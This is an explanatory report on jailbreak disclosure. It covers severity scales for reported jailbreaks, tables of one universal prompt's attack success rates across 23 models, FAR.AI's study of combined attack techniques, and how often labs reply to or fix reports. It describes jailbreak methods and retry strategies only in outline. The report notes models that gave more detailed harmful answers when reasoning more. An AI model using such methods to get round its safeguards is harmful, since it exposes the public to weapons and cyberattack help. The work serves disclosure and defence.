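|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4, the maximum | 4, the maximum |
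| Breadth | High | High |
| Ease of weaponization | High | High |
| Discoverability | 0, if the lab trusts her | Full score |

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's own example of a CJS-4 jailbreak, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. If the finder had sent the prompt privately to Anthropic instead, the jailbreak would have lost all its points for discoverability and might have dropped to CJS-3.

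A public jailbreak should score higher than a private one as an estimate of immediate risk, because far more people can use it. But if a lab also uses that score to decide which report to fix first, a researcher who follows the rules and keeps her prompt private will wait longer than one who posts it, even though both found the same weakness. If the lab tied payments to the score, it would also pay the rule-following researcher less.

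Keeping a technique confidential doesn't make it hard for others to find. Under Anthropic's wording, a technique scores zero if a trusted reporter stays silent about it, even if someone else could quickly find it. Pliny published a prompt with similar techniques soon after Barton-Cooper found his, so a low score based on one person's silence can become wrong without warning. Anthropic also decides which reporters to trust, and its biology bounty requires participants to sign an NDA. If it extended the scale to biology unchanged, its own NDA could lower the severity scores of the jailbreaks it receives.

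A lab could avoid most of this by giving each reported jailbreak two severity scores, one for now and one for if the technique leaked. It would use the first to decide whether to call staff in at the weekend and the second to set the deadline for the fix. If the technique did leak, staff would already know how serious it was.

0DIN, the outside bounty programme, does not consider secrecy when it grades severity, so the researcher's prompt would get the same score whether or not she posted it. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10. The share of tested developers whose models are vulnerable counts for 25% of the score, the share of vulnerable models for 15%, the range of subjects for 30% and the danger of the outputs for 30%.

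The number of affected developers strongly affects the score under that formula. A jailbreak with full marks for range and danger scores 6.7 if it works on models from one of five developers and on 5 of 31 models in total, but 9.0 if it works on models from four developers and on 20 of the 31. CJS has no equivalent axis, since its breadth axis covers the range of tasks. A lab fixing its own product may not need one, but it matters to anyone deciding how many other companies to warn, and how urgently.

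### Objections to a scale written by the labs

The Spanish security specialist Chema Alonso welcomed the draft. In El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), he writes that researchers often demonstrate a jailbreak's impact only by running it against a standard set of forbidden prompts, and that the new scale should make the real impact easier to understand. He has a point, because a 90% success rate means very little if the forbidden prompts ask for things any search engine would find, and capability gain addresses that weakness.

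The newsletter Resilient Cyber is more skeptical about who controls the scale. It compares the labs to software vendors who maintain the scoring system for their own flaws, and favors a body with wider membership, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security standards. OWASP is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, called AIVSS. The newsletter's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, so he has a stake in the recommendation. The founding members also include people from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the labs' influence but not remove it.

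Techzine raises a related suspicion in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, that the company's proposals are a bid to write rules for the whole industry. The outlet agrees that the June jailbreak was minor at most, though it admits it knows little about the details. Anthropic did publish a draft and ask for criticism, and governments were about to need some standard, whoever wrote it. But Anthropic had just lost its main product for 18 days, so it had an obvious interest in a scale that would have kept the product online.

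A different objection comes from experience with CVSS, the 0-to-10 scale that has been the standard way to rate software vulnerabilities for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS severity score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether an attacker can reach it in a particular system. It cites research that found using this score alone to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random. The US government has since stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies.

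CJS does a little better here, since discoverability and ease of weaponization both concern how soon an attack might happen. It still leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is much more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Anthropic can't know how every customer uses its model, so customers would have to adjust the grade themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most of them not to bother, as happened with CVSS.

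### From Anthropic's draft to an industry scale

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Tom's Hardware called the framework "strikingly similar" to Anthropic's draft but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write it.

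The Forum also scores jailbreaks on four axes, each from 0 to 3. It groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. The final rating combines the two groups and runs from low to critical. Capability gain limits how high or low the rating can go, so a jailbreak that adds no capability can't get a high rating just by being public and easy to use.

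To get the top score on scope, a jailbreak has to work across at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack without redesign. This is a looser standard for "universal" than FAR.AI's three-quarters success threshold, but the two measure different things, since an attack could meet FAR.AI's threshold by working very reliably within one category.

The Forum may have reduced the scoring penalty for jailbreaks reported only to the lab. According to Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak scores zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure. A prompt found in an afternoon meets none of these conditions, so it should score above zero even if the finder has told only the lab. Separating severity from likelihood would also let a lab base its repair deadline on severity alone.

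The Forum also says that a lab should still handle a finding that scores zero, using its ordinary policies and existing security ratings. This clarification is useful because a busy triage team could easily read the word "Informational" as permission to close the report.

The definition of the top score for capability gain will make independent grading harder. A jailbreak gets that score if the model performs about as well as it would with no safeguards, so a grader needs to know what the unprotected model can do. The developer knows this, and a government institute with special access might. An outside researcher almost never will, so she can argue for a high score but usually lacks the evidence to establish it.

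Since July, the main companies behind the Forum have moved towards a common scale, but adoption is still some way off. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it in the meantime. No lab appears to have announced that it uses the scale to grade outsiders' reports, and the framework, as Tom's Hardware describes it, includes no way for someone who reports a jailbreak to appeal.

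### No public scale for chemical and biological jailbreaks

Anthropic's scale and the Forum's both cover only cyber jailbreaks. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum's scale measures attempts to get past models' cybersecurity safeguards. A researcher who reports a CBRN jailbreak has no comparable public scale to cite if the lab calls the jailbreak minor.

Some of the cyber axes would transfer easily to chemical-weapons prompts, including whether a technique is public, how many kinds of request it unlocks and how much skill it needs. Capability gain is harder to grade. A tester can test a suspected software vulnerability on an isolated computer, then give the same code to weaker models for comparison. Nobody should test a nerve agent recipe that way, so graders have to rely on expert judgement about whether an answer is correct and how much it adds to published literature.

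The emphasis on experts might also need to change. Under CJS, a jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower for capability gain than one that speeds up professionals. This is reasonable in cybersecurity, because novices can already download attack tools. In biology, the main worry may be that a model gives someone with little training knowledge they lack. A jailbreak that does this could score too low on a scale copied from the cyber version.

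FAR.AI has shown that an outside group can compare labs on CBRN requests as well as cyber ones. Its results indicate how widely a jailbreak works but are less useful for judging how much an individual answer would help an attacker. The SecureBio biologist who reviewed answers from Barton-Cooper's jailbreak made that judgement. Whenever a lab and a reporter disagree, the lab could ask an outside specialist to do the same, under an NDA that covers the answers but lets the specialist publish the grade.

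## Do reported jailbreaks get fixed?

Developers do fix some reported jailbreaks, but outsiders can rarely tell how thorough a fix is or whether the report prompted it. Barton-Cooper began notifying labs of his cross-model jailbreak in September 2025. In test results he published the next year, the prompt failed almost every time on the newest models he tried from Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. It still worked fairly often on some of Google's models and nearly always on DeepSeek's. FAR.AI tried a much wider set of attacks on the same SpaceXAI model and found hundreds that worked.

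### Four meanings of "fixed"

A developer that says it has fixed a jailbreak may have blocked the exact prompt, blocked a family of similar prompts, made its next model more resistant, or withdrawn the vulnerable model.

| What the developer did | What can still go wrong | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked the reported prompt | Someone rewords it | The same prompt fails on many requests, on the model version and settings where it used to work |
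| Blocked a family of prompts | Someone uses an unrelated technique | New variations that the developer has never seen also fail |
| Hardened the next model | People go on using the old one | Old and new models take the same tests, including attacks that nobody reported |
| Retired the old model | Copies survive elsewhere, or its successor has the same weakness | Every service that offered the model now rejects requests for it |

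Developers apparently often block individual prompts. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's technical report on its tests, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) say they adapted public jailbreaks rather than copying them because they expected providers to have patched the exact prompts that circulate widely. The Indian Express's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that some people who find new jailbreaks hoard them so that companies won't close the loophole, so they evidently expect patches too.

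A finder who reruns her prompt and sees it fail has confirmed only that those words no longer work. To test whether the technique still works, someone has to write new variations after the fix and withhold them from the developer until the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar check, in which half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak test sets came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also ran regression tests, trying jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on the new model. A finder would want her jailbreak included in those tests, since a later update could otherwise undo the fix without anyone noticing.

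These tests covered only the model, without the classifiers used in OpenAI's products. The results can show that training made the model more resistant, but not whether the live product blocks a particular prompt.

Retiring a model is the most complete remedy for jailbreaks of that model. Barton-Cooper's prompt worked on every request he put to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic retired the model before he could finish testing it. DeepSeek can't retire its open-weight models in this way.

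Anyone checking a fix also needs to know which version of the model they are testing. In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, but ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex kept running the July versions. Someone who reported a jailbreak in Codex and retested it elsewhere could have been testing a different version under the same name.

### One prompt, 23 models

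Barton-Cooper inserted 179 harmful requests, covering CBRN weapons, explosives and cyberattacks, into the same template. He sent them to 23 models from seven developers and had Claude Sonnet 4 score the answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the 179 requests whose answers scored 1.

Where he could, he ran each model once with step-by-step reasoning off or at its minimum, and once with it set to high.

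| Developer | Model | ASR, little or no reasoning | ASR, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 56.4% | 21.8% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.1% | 25.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% | 98.9% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5% | 41.9% |
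| | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.8% | 53.6% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.6% | 2.8% |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 | Not tested | 11.2% |
| | Grok 4 Fast | 17.3% | 30.2% |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| | Grok 4.5 | 0% | 0.6% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | Not tested |
| | Muse Spark 1.1 | 0.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 | Not tested | 99.4% |
| | V3.2 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| | V4 Pro | 99.4% | 97.2% |
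| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| | Kimi K3 | 20.1% | 0% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 13.4% | 0% |

Anthropic's and Meta's models both went from almost no resistance to almost complete resistance, possibly by different means. When a filter blocks a request, the developer's system often returns an empty answer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 returned empty answers to 114 of the 179 jailbroken requests with little reasoning and to all 179 with high reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every request without returning any empty answers, so its resistance may come mostly from training.

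Google improved more gradually, and its averages combine very different results for cyber and other requests. With little reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro fully answered 26 of the 29 cyber requests but only 35 of the other 150. The prompt therefore still met FAR.AI's three-quarters threshold for a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on this model, even though it worked on only about a third of requests overall.

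DeepSeek's results show no sign of a fix. Its open weights can't fully explain this, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are also open-weight and resisted every request with reasoning on. Kimi K3 explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning records, but with reasoning off it fully answered one request in five. A developer that tested Kimi K3 only at high reasoning could honestly declare the problem fixed while users could still exploit it with reasoning off.

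More reasoning didn't help every model resist the jailbreak. The prompt worked slightly better on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro at high reasoning, and Barton-Cooper found that these models used the extra reasoning to give more detailed harmful answers.

The smallest figures are the least certain. About 1% of the scored successes were borderline cases that the automated judge probably misclassified, and Muse Spark's single success may not have been real. The strict threshold also excludes dangerous answers that scored just below the top score. Some models answer a few of these requests even without a jailbreak. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 15, mostly describing the information as public knowledge. A low ASR may therefore partly reflect which requests a developer allows rather than any remaining effect of the jailbreak.

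None of the 23 models is OpenAI's, so these tests can't show whether OpenAI fixed the jailbreak. 0DIN, the outside bounty programme, does include OpenAI in its rankings, which show how many jailbreaks validated by researchers still work on each model. On one version of the list, 36% of 1,385 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.4, 34% against Grok 4.20, and 18% of a slightly larger set against Gemini 3.5 Flash. Many known jailbreaks evidently still work, but they weren't necessarily reported to the developers.

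### Did the report cause the improvement?

It is hard to establish whether a report led to a fix, even when a model's safeguards seem to have improved. Barton-Cooper found Grok 4 among the easiest models to jailbreak between September and November 2025, but in his later tests the prompt worked on only 11.2% of requests. Since this was the same model and not a replacement, SpaceXAI had apparently strengthened its safeguards after release. The timing fits his October report, but he says the cause is unconfirmed, and he published no success rate from 2025 for comparison.

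The timing also fits other explanations. He noticed that Grok's visible reasoning now often mentioned a flag for biological risk just before the model refused a biology question. This looks more like a general biosecurity measure than a response to one prompt. FAR.AI's results also suggest this. An expert's attacks included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in every other field, including chemistry, Timm and colleagues found at least as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3. Barton-Cooper's email had included an excerpt about a chemical weapon. SpaceXAI could also have learned of the technique from the similar prompt that Pliny the Liberator published.

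Anthropic introduced its "constitutional classifiers", filters against universal jailbreaks, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, four months before Barton-Cooper found his prompt. At least some of the resistance he measured probably came from work that was already under way.

The simplest evidence that a report led to a fix would be a statement from the developer. Without one, a researcher could compare the reported prompt with another that the developer doesn't know about. Suppose both work on 80% of requests in March and she reports only the first. If the first works on 5% in April and the second still works on 78%, her report is the likely cause. If both fall to 5%, a general update is more likely. This test would require her to keep a working jailbreak from the developer for a month, which is hard to justify for weapons prompts. An old public jailbreak that still works would be almost as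 good a comparison, and she wouldn't have to withhold a new one.

### FAR.AI's wider set of attacks

FAR.AI tested fewer models than Barton-Cooper but used many prompts instead of one. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online communities. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand. The team focused on four flagship models and tested three earlier ones for comparison.

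The researchers had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. To save money, they first tried each combination on 8 requests in a field and dropped it if it failed on more than half. The remaining combinations had to work on at least half of another 24 requests, then on at least three quarters of the full 72. A combination that passed the last test in any field counted as a universal jailbreak.

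| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, although the expert had not tailored them to any one model. The true counts may be higher. The researchers checked their automated graders against human judgements on 600 answers and found that the graders had missed about 24% of the real successes and counted about 2% of the failures as successes.

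The zeros are more limited evidence because FAR.AI left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses. Such attacks are often the most effective against well-defended models. GPT-5.6 wasn't immune, since the UK AI Security Institute jailbroke it.

FAR.AI had also reported flaws to both successful companies before. In 2025 it found serious weaknesses in the safeguards of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 and worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on them, according to its newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025). Those reports may have helped the companies harden later models. But companies that already invest heavily in safeguards may also be more willing to work with outside testers.

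### Why Grok 4.5 did well on one test and badly on the other

With reasoning set to high, Grok 4.5 gave only one top-scoring answer to Barton-Cooper's 179 requests, and that answer was incomplete. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 at the same setting. The two studies used different requests and grading, but a gap this large is almost certainly due to their different attacks.

SpaceXAI may have blocked Barton-Cooper's prompt, or the family it belongs to, without blocking other techniques. His results also suggest that Grok models resisted the prompt by refusing on their own. A filter blocked 30% to 41% of the harmful requests when he sent them plainly, but none when he put them inside his template. If the filter also missed FAR.AI's attacks, little else would have stopped any combination that got past the model's own refusals.

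A third test supports FAR.AI's finding about Grok 4.5. The security company F5 (2026) ranked the model last for security in August. Grok 4.7 placed third in a later version of the ranking, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. SpaceXAI may have responded to the criticism, or the newer model may have had better training. Rerunning FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations on Grok 4.7 would show how far the improvement extends.

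If SpaceXAI did act on Barton-Cooper's report, he could fairly call the problem he reported resolved. Someone deciding whether to trust Grok 4.5 with dangerous chemistry questions would need FAR.AI's result instead.

### What the labs said about the results

FAR.AI sent frontier companies an uncensored version of its report before publication to check the facts and help them improve their safeguards. It therefore disclosed hundreds of jailbreaks to the companies as well as ranking models.

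Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not "a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security" because jailbreaks differ in severity. He said Google was constantly working to improve its safeguards and used several layers of protection. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman said the results reflected the company's sustained investment. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to WIRED. No company said in its published reply whether it had fixed the jailbreaks FAR.AI sent it.

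Shah's point about severity is fair. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were detailed and on topic, but not that they were correct or would help an attacker much. They argue that checking this wouldn't change the ranking, given the large differences between models, and outside specialists had reviewed half of the requests for potential harm. Google could still be right that some of the 249 jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro matter little. Google would be more convincing if it said which ones it considered serious and what it had done about them.

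Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told WIRED that some companies clearly know how to defend against at least these attacks, and asked why others don't use the same methods.

### Why a low success rate is not closure

Barton-Cooper's prompt worked on 11 of 179 requests (about 6%) to Grok 4.1 Fast with high reasoning. An attacker could still succeed by retrying. If each attempt is independent, 11 attempts give about a 49% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.94^11).

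Independence is a strong assumption, and a single run over 179 requests can't test it. Two models could both score 6% on a set of 100 requests.

- On the first model, every request has a 6% chance each time. After 11 attempts at each, the attacker has answers to about 50 of them.
- On the second, 6 requests always work and 94 never do. After 11 attempts at each, the attacker still has only 6 answers.

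Real models are probably somewhere in between. To find out where, a tester has to send each request many times. A developer that wants to show it has closed a jailbreak could publish the success rate after, say, 10 and 100 attempts, as well as the usual rate after one.

Retrying also gives the developer more chances to notice the pattern and close the attacker's account. At a 6% success rate per attempt, getting one full answer takes about 17 attempts on average, so a project that needs ten answers would take about 170. Barton-Cooper and FAR.AI both measured whether the model answered, but neither measured whether the developer would have closed the account.

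A skilled attacker will change strategy when a prompt fails. OpenAI tests for this in its work on GPT-6 Astra with automated attackers that adapt to the model's answers. For any given number of attempts, it counts the defence as successful only if the model withstands all of them, which is a much harder test than an average success rate.

A prompt that fails on all 179 requests could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.7% on similar requests (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

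### Fixes on record

FAR.AI credits OpenAI with one clear fix in 2025. While testing GPT-5 for OpenAI, FAR.AI got past all the safeguards that operate during a conversation, and OpenAI mitigated the vulnerability before release. FAR.AI said it would publish more after a disclosure period, so its newsletter does not include details of what OpenAI changed or how well the change worked. Davies said in his talk that his team at the UK AI Security Institute found and reported a number of attacks on ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, then worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them.

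The Decoder reports that the institute's testers later took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version.

*GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, an article by the security vendor Penligent, says the testers found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round before launch. OpenAI said it had reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks they reported. But the testers kept finding new universal jailbreaks, so any fixes between rounds had not solved the wider problem.

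All of these reports came from organisations already working with the developer. Those organisations could explain the attack to the right engineers and often test the model again. In Kuszmar's case, the nearest equivalent for an independent finder, CERT/CC called the flaw "mitigated" on a day when journalists could still exploit it.

### A fix that did not last

FAR.AI's other example from 2025 has better measurements, although it doesn't involve a jailbreak. Its researchers tested whether models would try to persuade people to accept harmful ideas, such as joining a terrorist group. Many models complied with a plain request. FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, then found that the current Gemini 2.5 Pro and the new GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried far less often, with some rates falling by more than 50 percentage points. FAR.AI says its disclosure led Google and OpenAI to make fixes.

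Six months later, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused on the most harmful topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them, though its rate fell to about 25% with high reasoning.

Kowal and colleagues then tested the versions of Gemini Pro released over the previous year. The rate rose and fell sharply, with no overall trend towards refusal. This weakens the earlier claim about Google, because the improvement after FAR.AI's disclosure could have been one of these swings. If Google made a deliberate fix in 2025, it did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro.

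Someone who reports a jailbreak and is told it has been fixed can't assume that the next model will resist it. Regression tests would catch a relapse before release only if the developer has kept the prompt and runs it on every new model.

### How long should a fix take?

FAR.AI is optimistic that developers could easily fix the weaknesses it found. Timm and colleagues write that vulnerabilities automated tools can easily find "can also be easily patched". In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already defend against each class. Google thinks that correcting a model's behaviour takes long-term work.

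FAR.AI's report partly supports Google, because it attributes the strongest safeguards FAR.AI tested to more than a year of work on layered defences. Matt Fredrikson, a computer science professor who also runs the AI security company Gray Swan, told The Indian Express that guardrails will probably remain a challenge for some time. His company sells help with this problem, but Davies, who works for a government, was no more hopeful. He said his team had come up with more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders had made progress.

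Much of the disagreement comes from using "fix" for different tasks. A developer can block a reported prompt quickly, as Anthropic did when it trained a classifier against the Fable 5 technique in under three weeks. Making a model resist attacks that nobody has reported yet takes far longer. Google can reasonably say it needs years for that, but this doesn't explain why it would need years to block a reported prompt.

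Fast fixes can also create problems for users. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and that this can create friction. A developer that meets a deadline with a broad filter may need more time later to narrow it.

A company that starts now may need less time than the leaders did, because the leaders have published many of their methods. Meta's results suggest that rapid improvement is possible. Barton-Cooper's prompt worked on nearly every request to Llama 4 Maverick and on almost none to Muse Spark 1.1. This is only one prompt, though, and neither model was in FAR.AI's tests.

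A reporter could therefore ask the developer for a date for blocking her prompt, another for testing variations of it, and a commitment to test the prompt and its variations on the next model before release. The first date could be days or weeks away. If the developer says even blocking the prompt will take a year, she can reasonably ask how her jailbreak differs from those that other companies have blocked within weeks.

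## How often and how fast do labs reply, and why is so little known?

Nobody outside the labs can say how often they answer jailbreak reports or how long they take. No large developer appears to publish the number of jailbreak reports it receives from outsiders. There are only a few public cases in which someone told a known number of companies about a jailbreak and then said which ones answered. One of seven companies gave a statement in the first case, and one of nine replied in the second. Both samples are too small to give a reliable rate, and the first count probably misses some replies.

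### What to measure

When a researcher says a lab ignored her report, she may mean that the lab never confirmed receipt, that no person wrote back, or that her jailbreak still works. A lab can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a full answer has to measure each separately.

| Measure | Definition | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement rate | Share of reports whose receipt the lab confirms within a stated time | An automated email counts |
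| Time to first human reply | Days from sending the report to the first message a person wrote about it | Template messages and referrals count; averages leave out reports that got no reply |
| Time to triage | Days until the lab says whether the report is in scope, whether it could reproduce the jailbreak and how serious it is | Quick rejections shorten it |
| Acceptance rate | Share of reports the lab judges valid | Depends on the scope rules and on how good the reports are |
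| Time to fix | Days until the technique stops working | Depends on what counts as fixed; averages leave out jailbreaks that still work |
| Recurrence | Share of fixed jailbreaks that work again on a later version or model | Someone has to keep testing |

SpaceXAI automatically acknowledged the report Barton-Cooper emailed and sent no human reply, but it may have fixed the problem.

The reply rate is the share of reports that get a human answer within a stated time, such as 30 days. The time limit matters because replies keep arriving over time, so a lab that counts them after a year can look better than one that counts them after a week. The figures also need to separate jailbreaks from ordinary security bugs, because labs usually handle the two through different channels.

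### Promises and bounty statistics

In the largest study of AI companies' disclosure policies, Piao and colleagues found that 65% of the policies that mention AI flaws give a concrete timeline for responding. Among policies that don't mention AI, only 31% say anything about response times, and some of those promise only a reply as soon as possible. The researchers did not test whether companies kept these promises.

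Many of the labs' promises to reply probably don't cover jailbreaks. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but this may not apply to jailbreaks. OpenAI's older rules on Bugcrowd promise a "prompt initial response" without giving a number of days, and they exclude jailbreaks.

The bounty platforms do measure response times. HackerOne tracks how long a company takes to first respond to a report, triage it, pay for it and close it as resolved. In an undated post, *The Journey to 100% Responsive Programs*, HackerOne says it shows each programme's response metrics on the programme's page. At the time, 84% of active programmes met its standards, and the average payment came 27 business days after triage. These figures cover the whole platform and don't separate jailbreaks from other reports.

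HackerOne presumably records the same times for Anthropic's biology bounty, which runs on its platform. If so, the bounty is one of the few programs that already have good data on jailbreak reports, but Anthropic does not appear to have published any of it.

Several news outlets have reported figures for OpenAI's bounties on Bugcrowd.

| Date | What OpenAI had done | Source | Does it cover jailbreaks? |
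|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Accepted 14 vulnerabilities in the first days; confirmed or rejected reports within two hours on average | Fortune | No, out of scope |
| Mid-June 2023 | Accepted 50 vulnerabilities | The Record | No, out of scope |
| March 2025 | Rewarded 209 submissions | eWeek | No, out of scope |
| Spring 2026 | Rewarded 417 security reports, and 2 under the new Safety Bug Bounty | Quinn | No, out of scope in both |

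The figures come from Fortune (2023), The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* and Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Nearly all of the figures count reports that OpenAI accepted or paid for. Nobody can calculate an acceptance rate without also knowing how many reports OpenAI received.

The two-hour average is the only response time among them, but it may not reflect how long labs take to review a jailbreak. Someone who submitted one that week could have received a quick rejection because jailbreaks were out of scope, which would lower the average even though nobody had looked at the jailbreak.

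### Seven vendors and one statement

CERT/CC's note on two systemic jailbreaks, VU#667211, published on 25 April 2025, is the best public record of how several labs responded to the same report. It lists when CERT/CC notified each of seven vendors and whether CERT/CC received a statement from them.

| Vendor | Notified (2025) | Statement | Days until the statement, or until publication if there was none | Status for first jailbreak | Status for second jailbreak |
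|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 27 March | 21 | Not affected | Unknown |
| Anthropic | 6 March | None | 50 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | 6 March | None | 50 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | None | 50 | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI | 6 March | None | 50 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | 18 March | None | 38 | Unknown | Unknown |
| X | 8 April | None | 17 | Unknown | Unknown |

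One of seven vendors (14%) gave a statement. X had 17 days to respond before publication, less time than DeepSeek took to answer. Without X, the rate is one in six (17%).

DeepSeek replied with a statement but did not announce a fix. The company thanked CERT/CC, called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and said it would keep improving its model's protections. CERT/CC recorded DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, although elsewhere the same note lists DeepSeek among the affected services.

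The true reply rate may be higher than 14%. A company could have written back to CERT/CC without submitting a formal statement, or dealt with the reporters directly. OpenAI's comment on Kuszmar's jailbreak was missing from the vendor list in CERT/CC's earlier note. CERT/CC also writes in VU#667211 that "various affected vendors have provided statements" and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. That note's vendor list contains only one statement, so either the list omits some replies or the sentence is wrong.

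Microsoft's Copilot is on the list of affected services, but Microsoft has no listed notification date, so readers can't tell whether CERT/CC notified the company.

### An interval that is not a time to fix

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for flaws in AI models, publishes dated entries for the jailbreaks it buys. One entry, *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Patent Litigation Framing" Tactic*, gives a disclosure date of 15 July 2025 and a publication date of 6 April 2026. Someone compiling statistics might take the 265 days between them for the time the developers needed to fix the jailbreak.

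The time between the "disclosed" and publication dates in 0DIN's entry doesn't measure how long a fix took, because neither date depends on a fix. 0DIN is an intermediary whose own team evaluates reports. According to CyberMaterial, 0DIN contacts the affected vendor after the researcher accepts its offer to buy the information. "Disclosed" could therefore mean the day the finder told 0DIN or the day 0DIN told the developers. 0DIN decided when to publish. The entry doesn't include the date a developer replied or the date the jailbreak stopped working.

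The entry also covers 18 models from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Even if one company fixed the problem on the day of publication, the others might have fixed it months earlier or not at all.

The 265 days weren't quite an embargo either, because 0DIN advertises that customers of its threat feed get full prompts and early access. People outside the affected companies may therefore have had the details before April.

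### Replies recorded in research papers

Researchers who publish a jailbreak often add a paragraph about whom they told. These paragraphs are the other main source of data, and their contents vary a lot.

The clearest count comes from *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), in which DexAI researchers tested 25 models from nine providers. They contacted all nine companies before publishing, and only Anthropic responded, saying it was reviewing the findings, according to eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*. That is a reply rate of 11%, though eWeek does not say how long the companies had to answer.

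All seven vendors in CERT/CC's note are also among these nine, if X and xAI count as one. DeepSeek answered CERT/CC but apparently not DexAI, while Anthropic did the reverse. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied within days, but that messages to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and on 20 May received "no meaningful feedback". The team then emailed individual safety researchers whose addresses were on Anthropic's papers, and one promised to pass the report on.

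These researchers said they had found no other way to report a jailbreak to Anthropic. Anthropic listed a second address for jailbreaks in its security bounty rules that May, which they had apparently missed. Their experience supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that personal contacts work where published addresses fail. The three cases are poor evidence for ranking the labs, because each company that replied in one case seems to have been silent in another.

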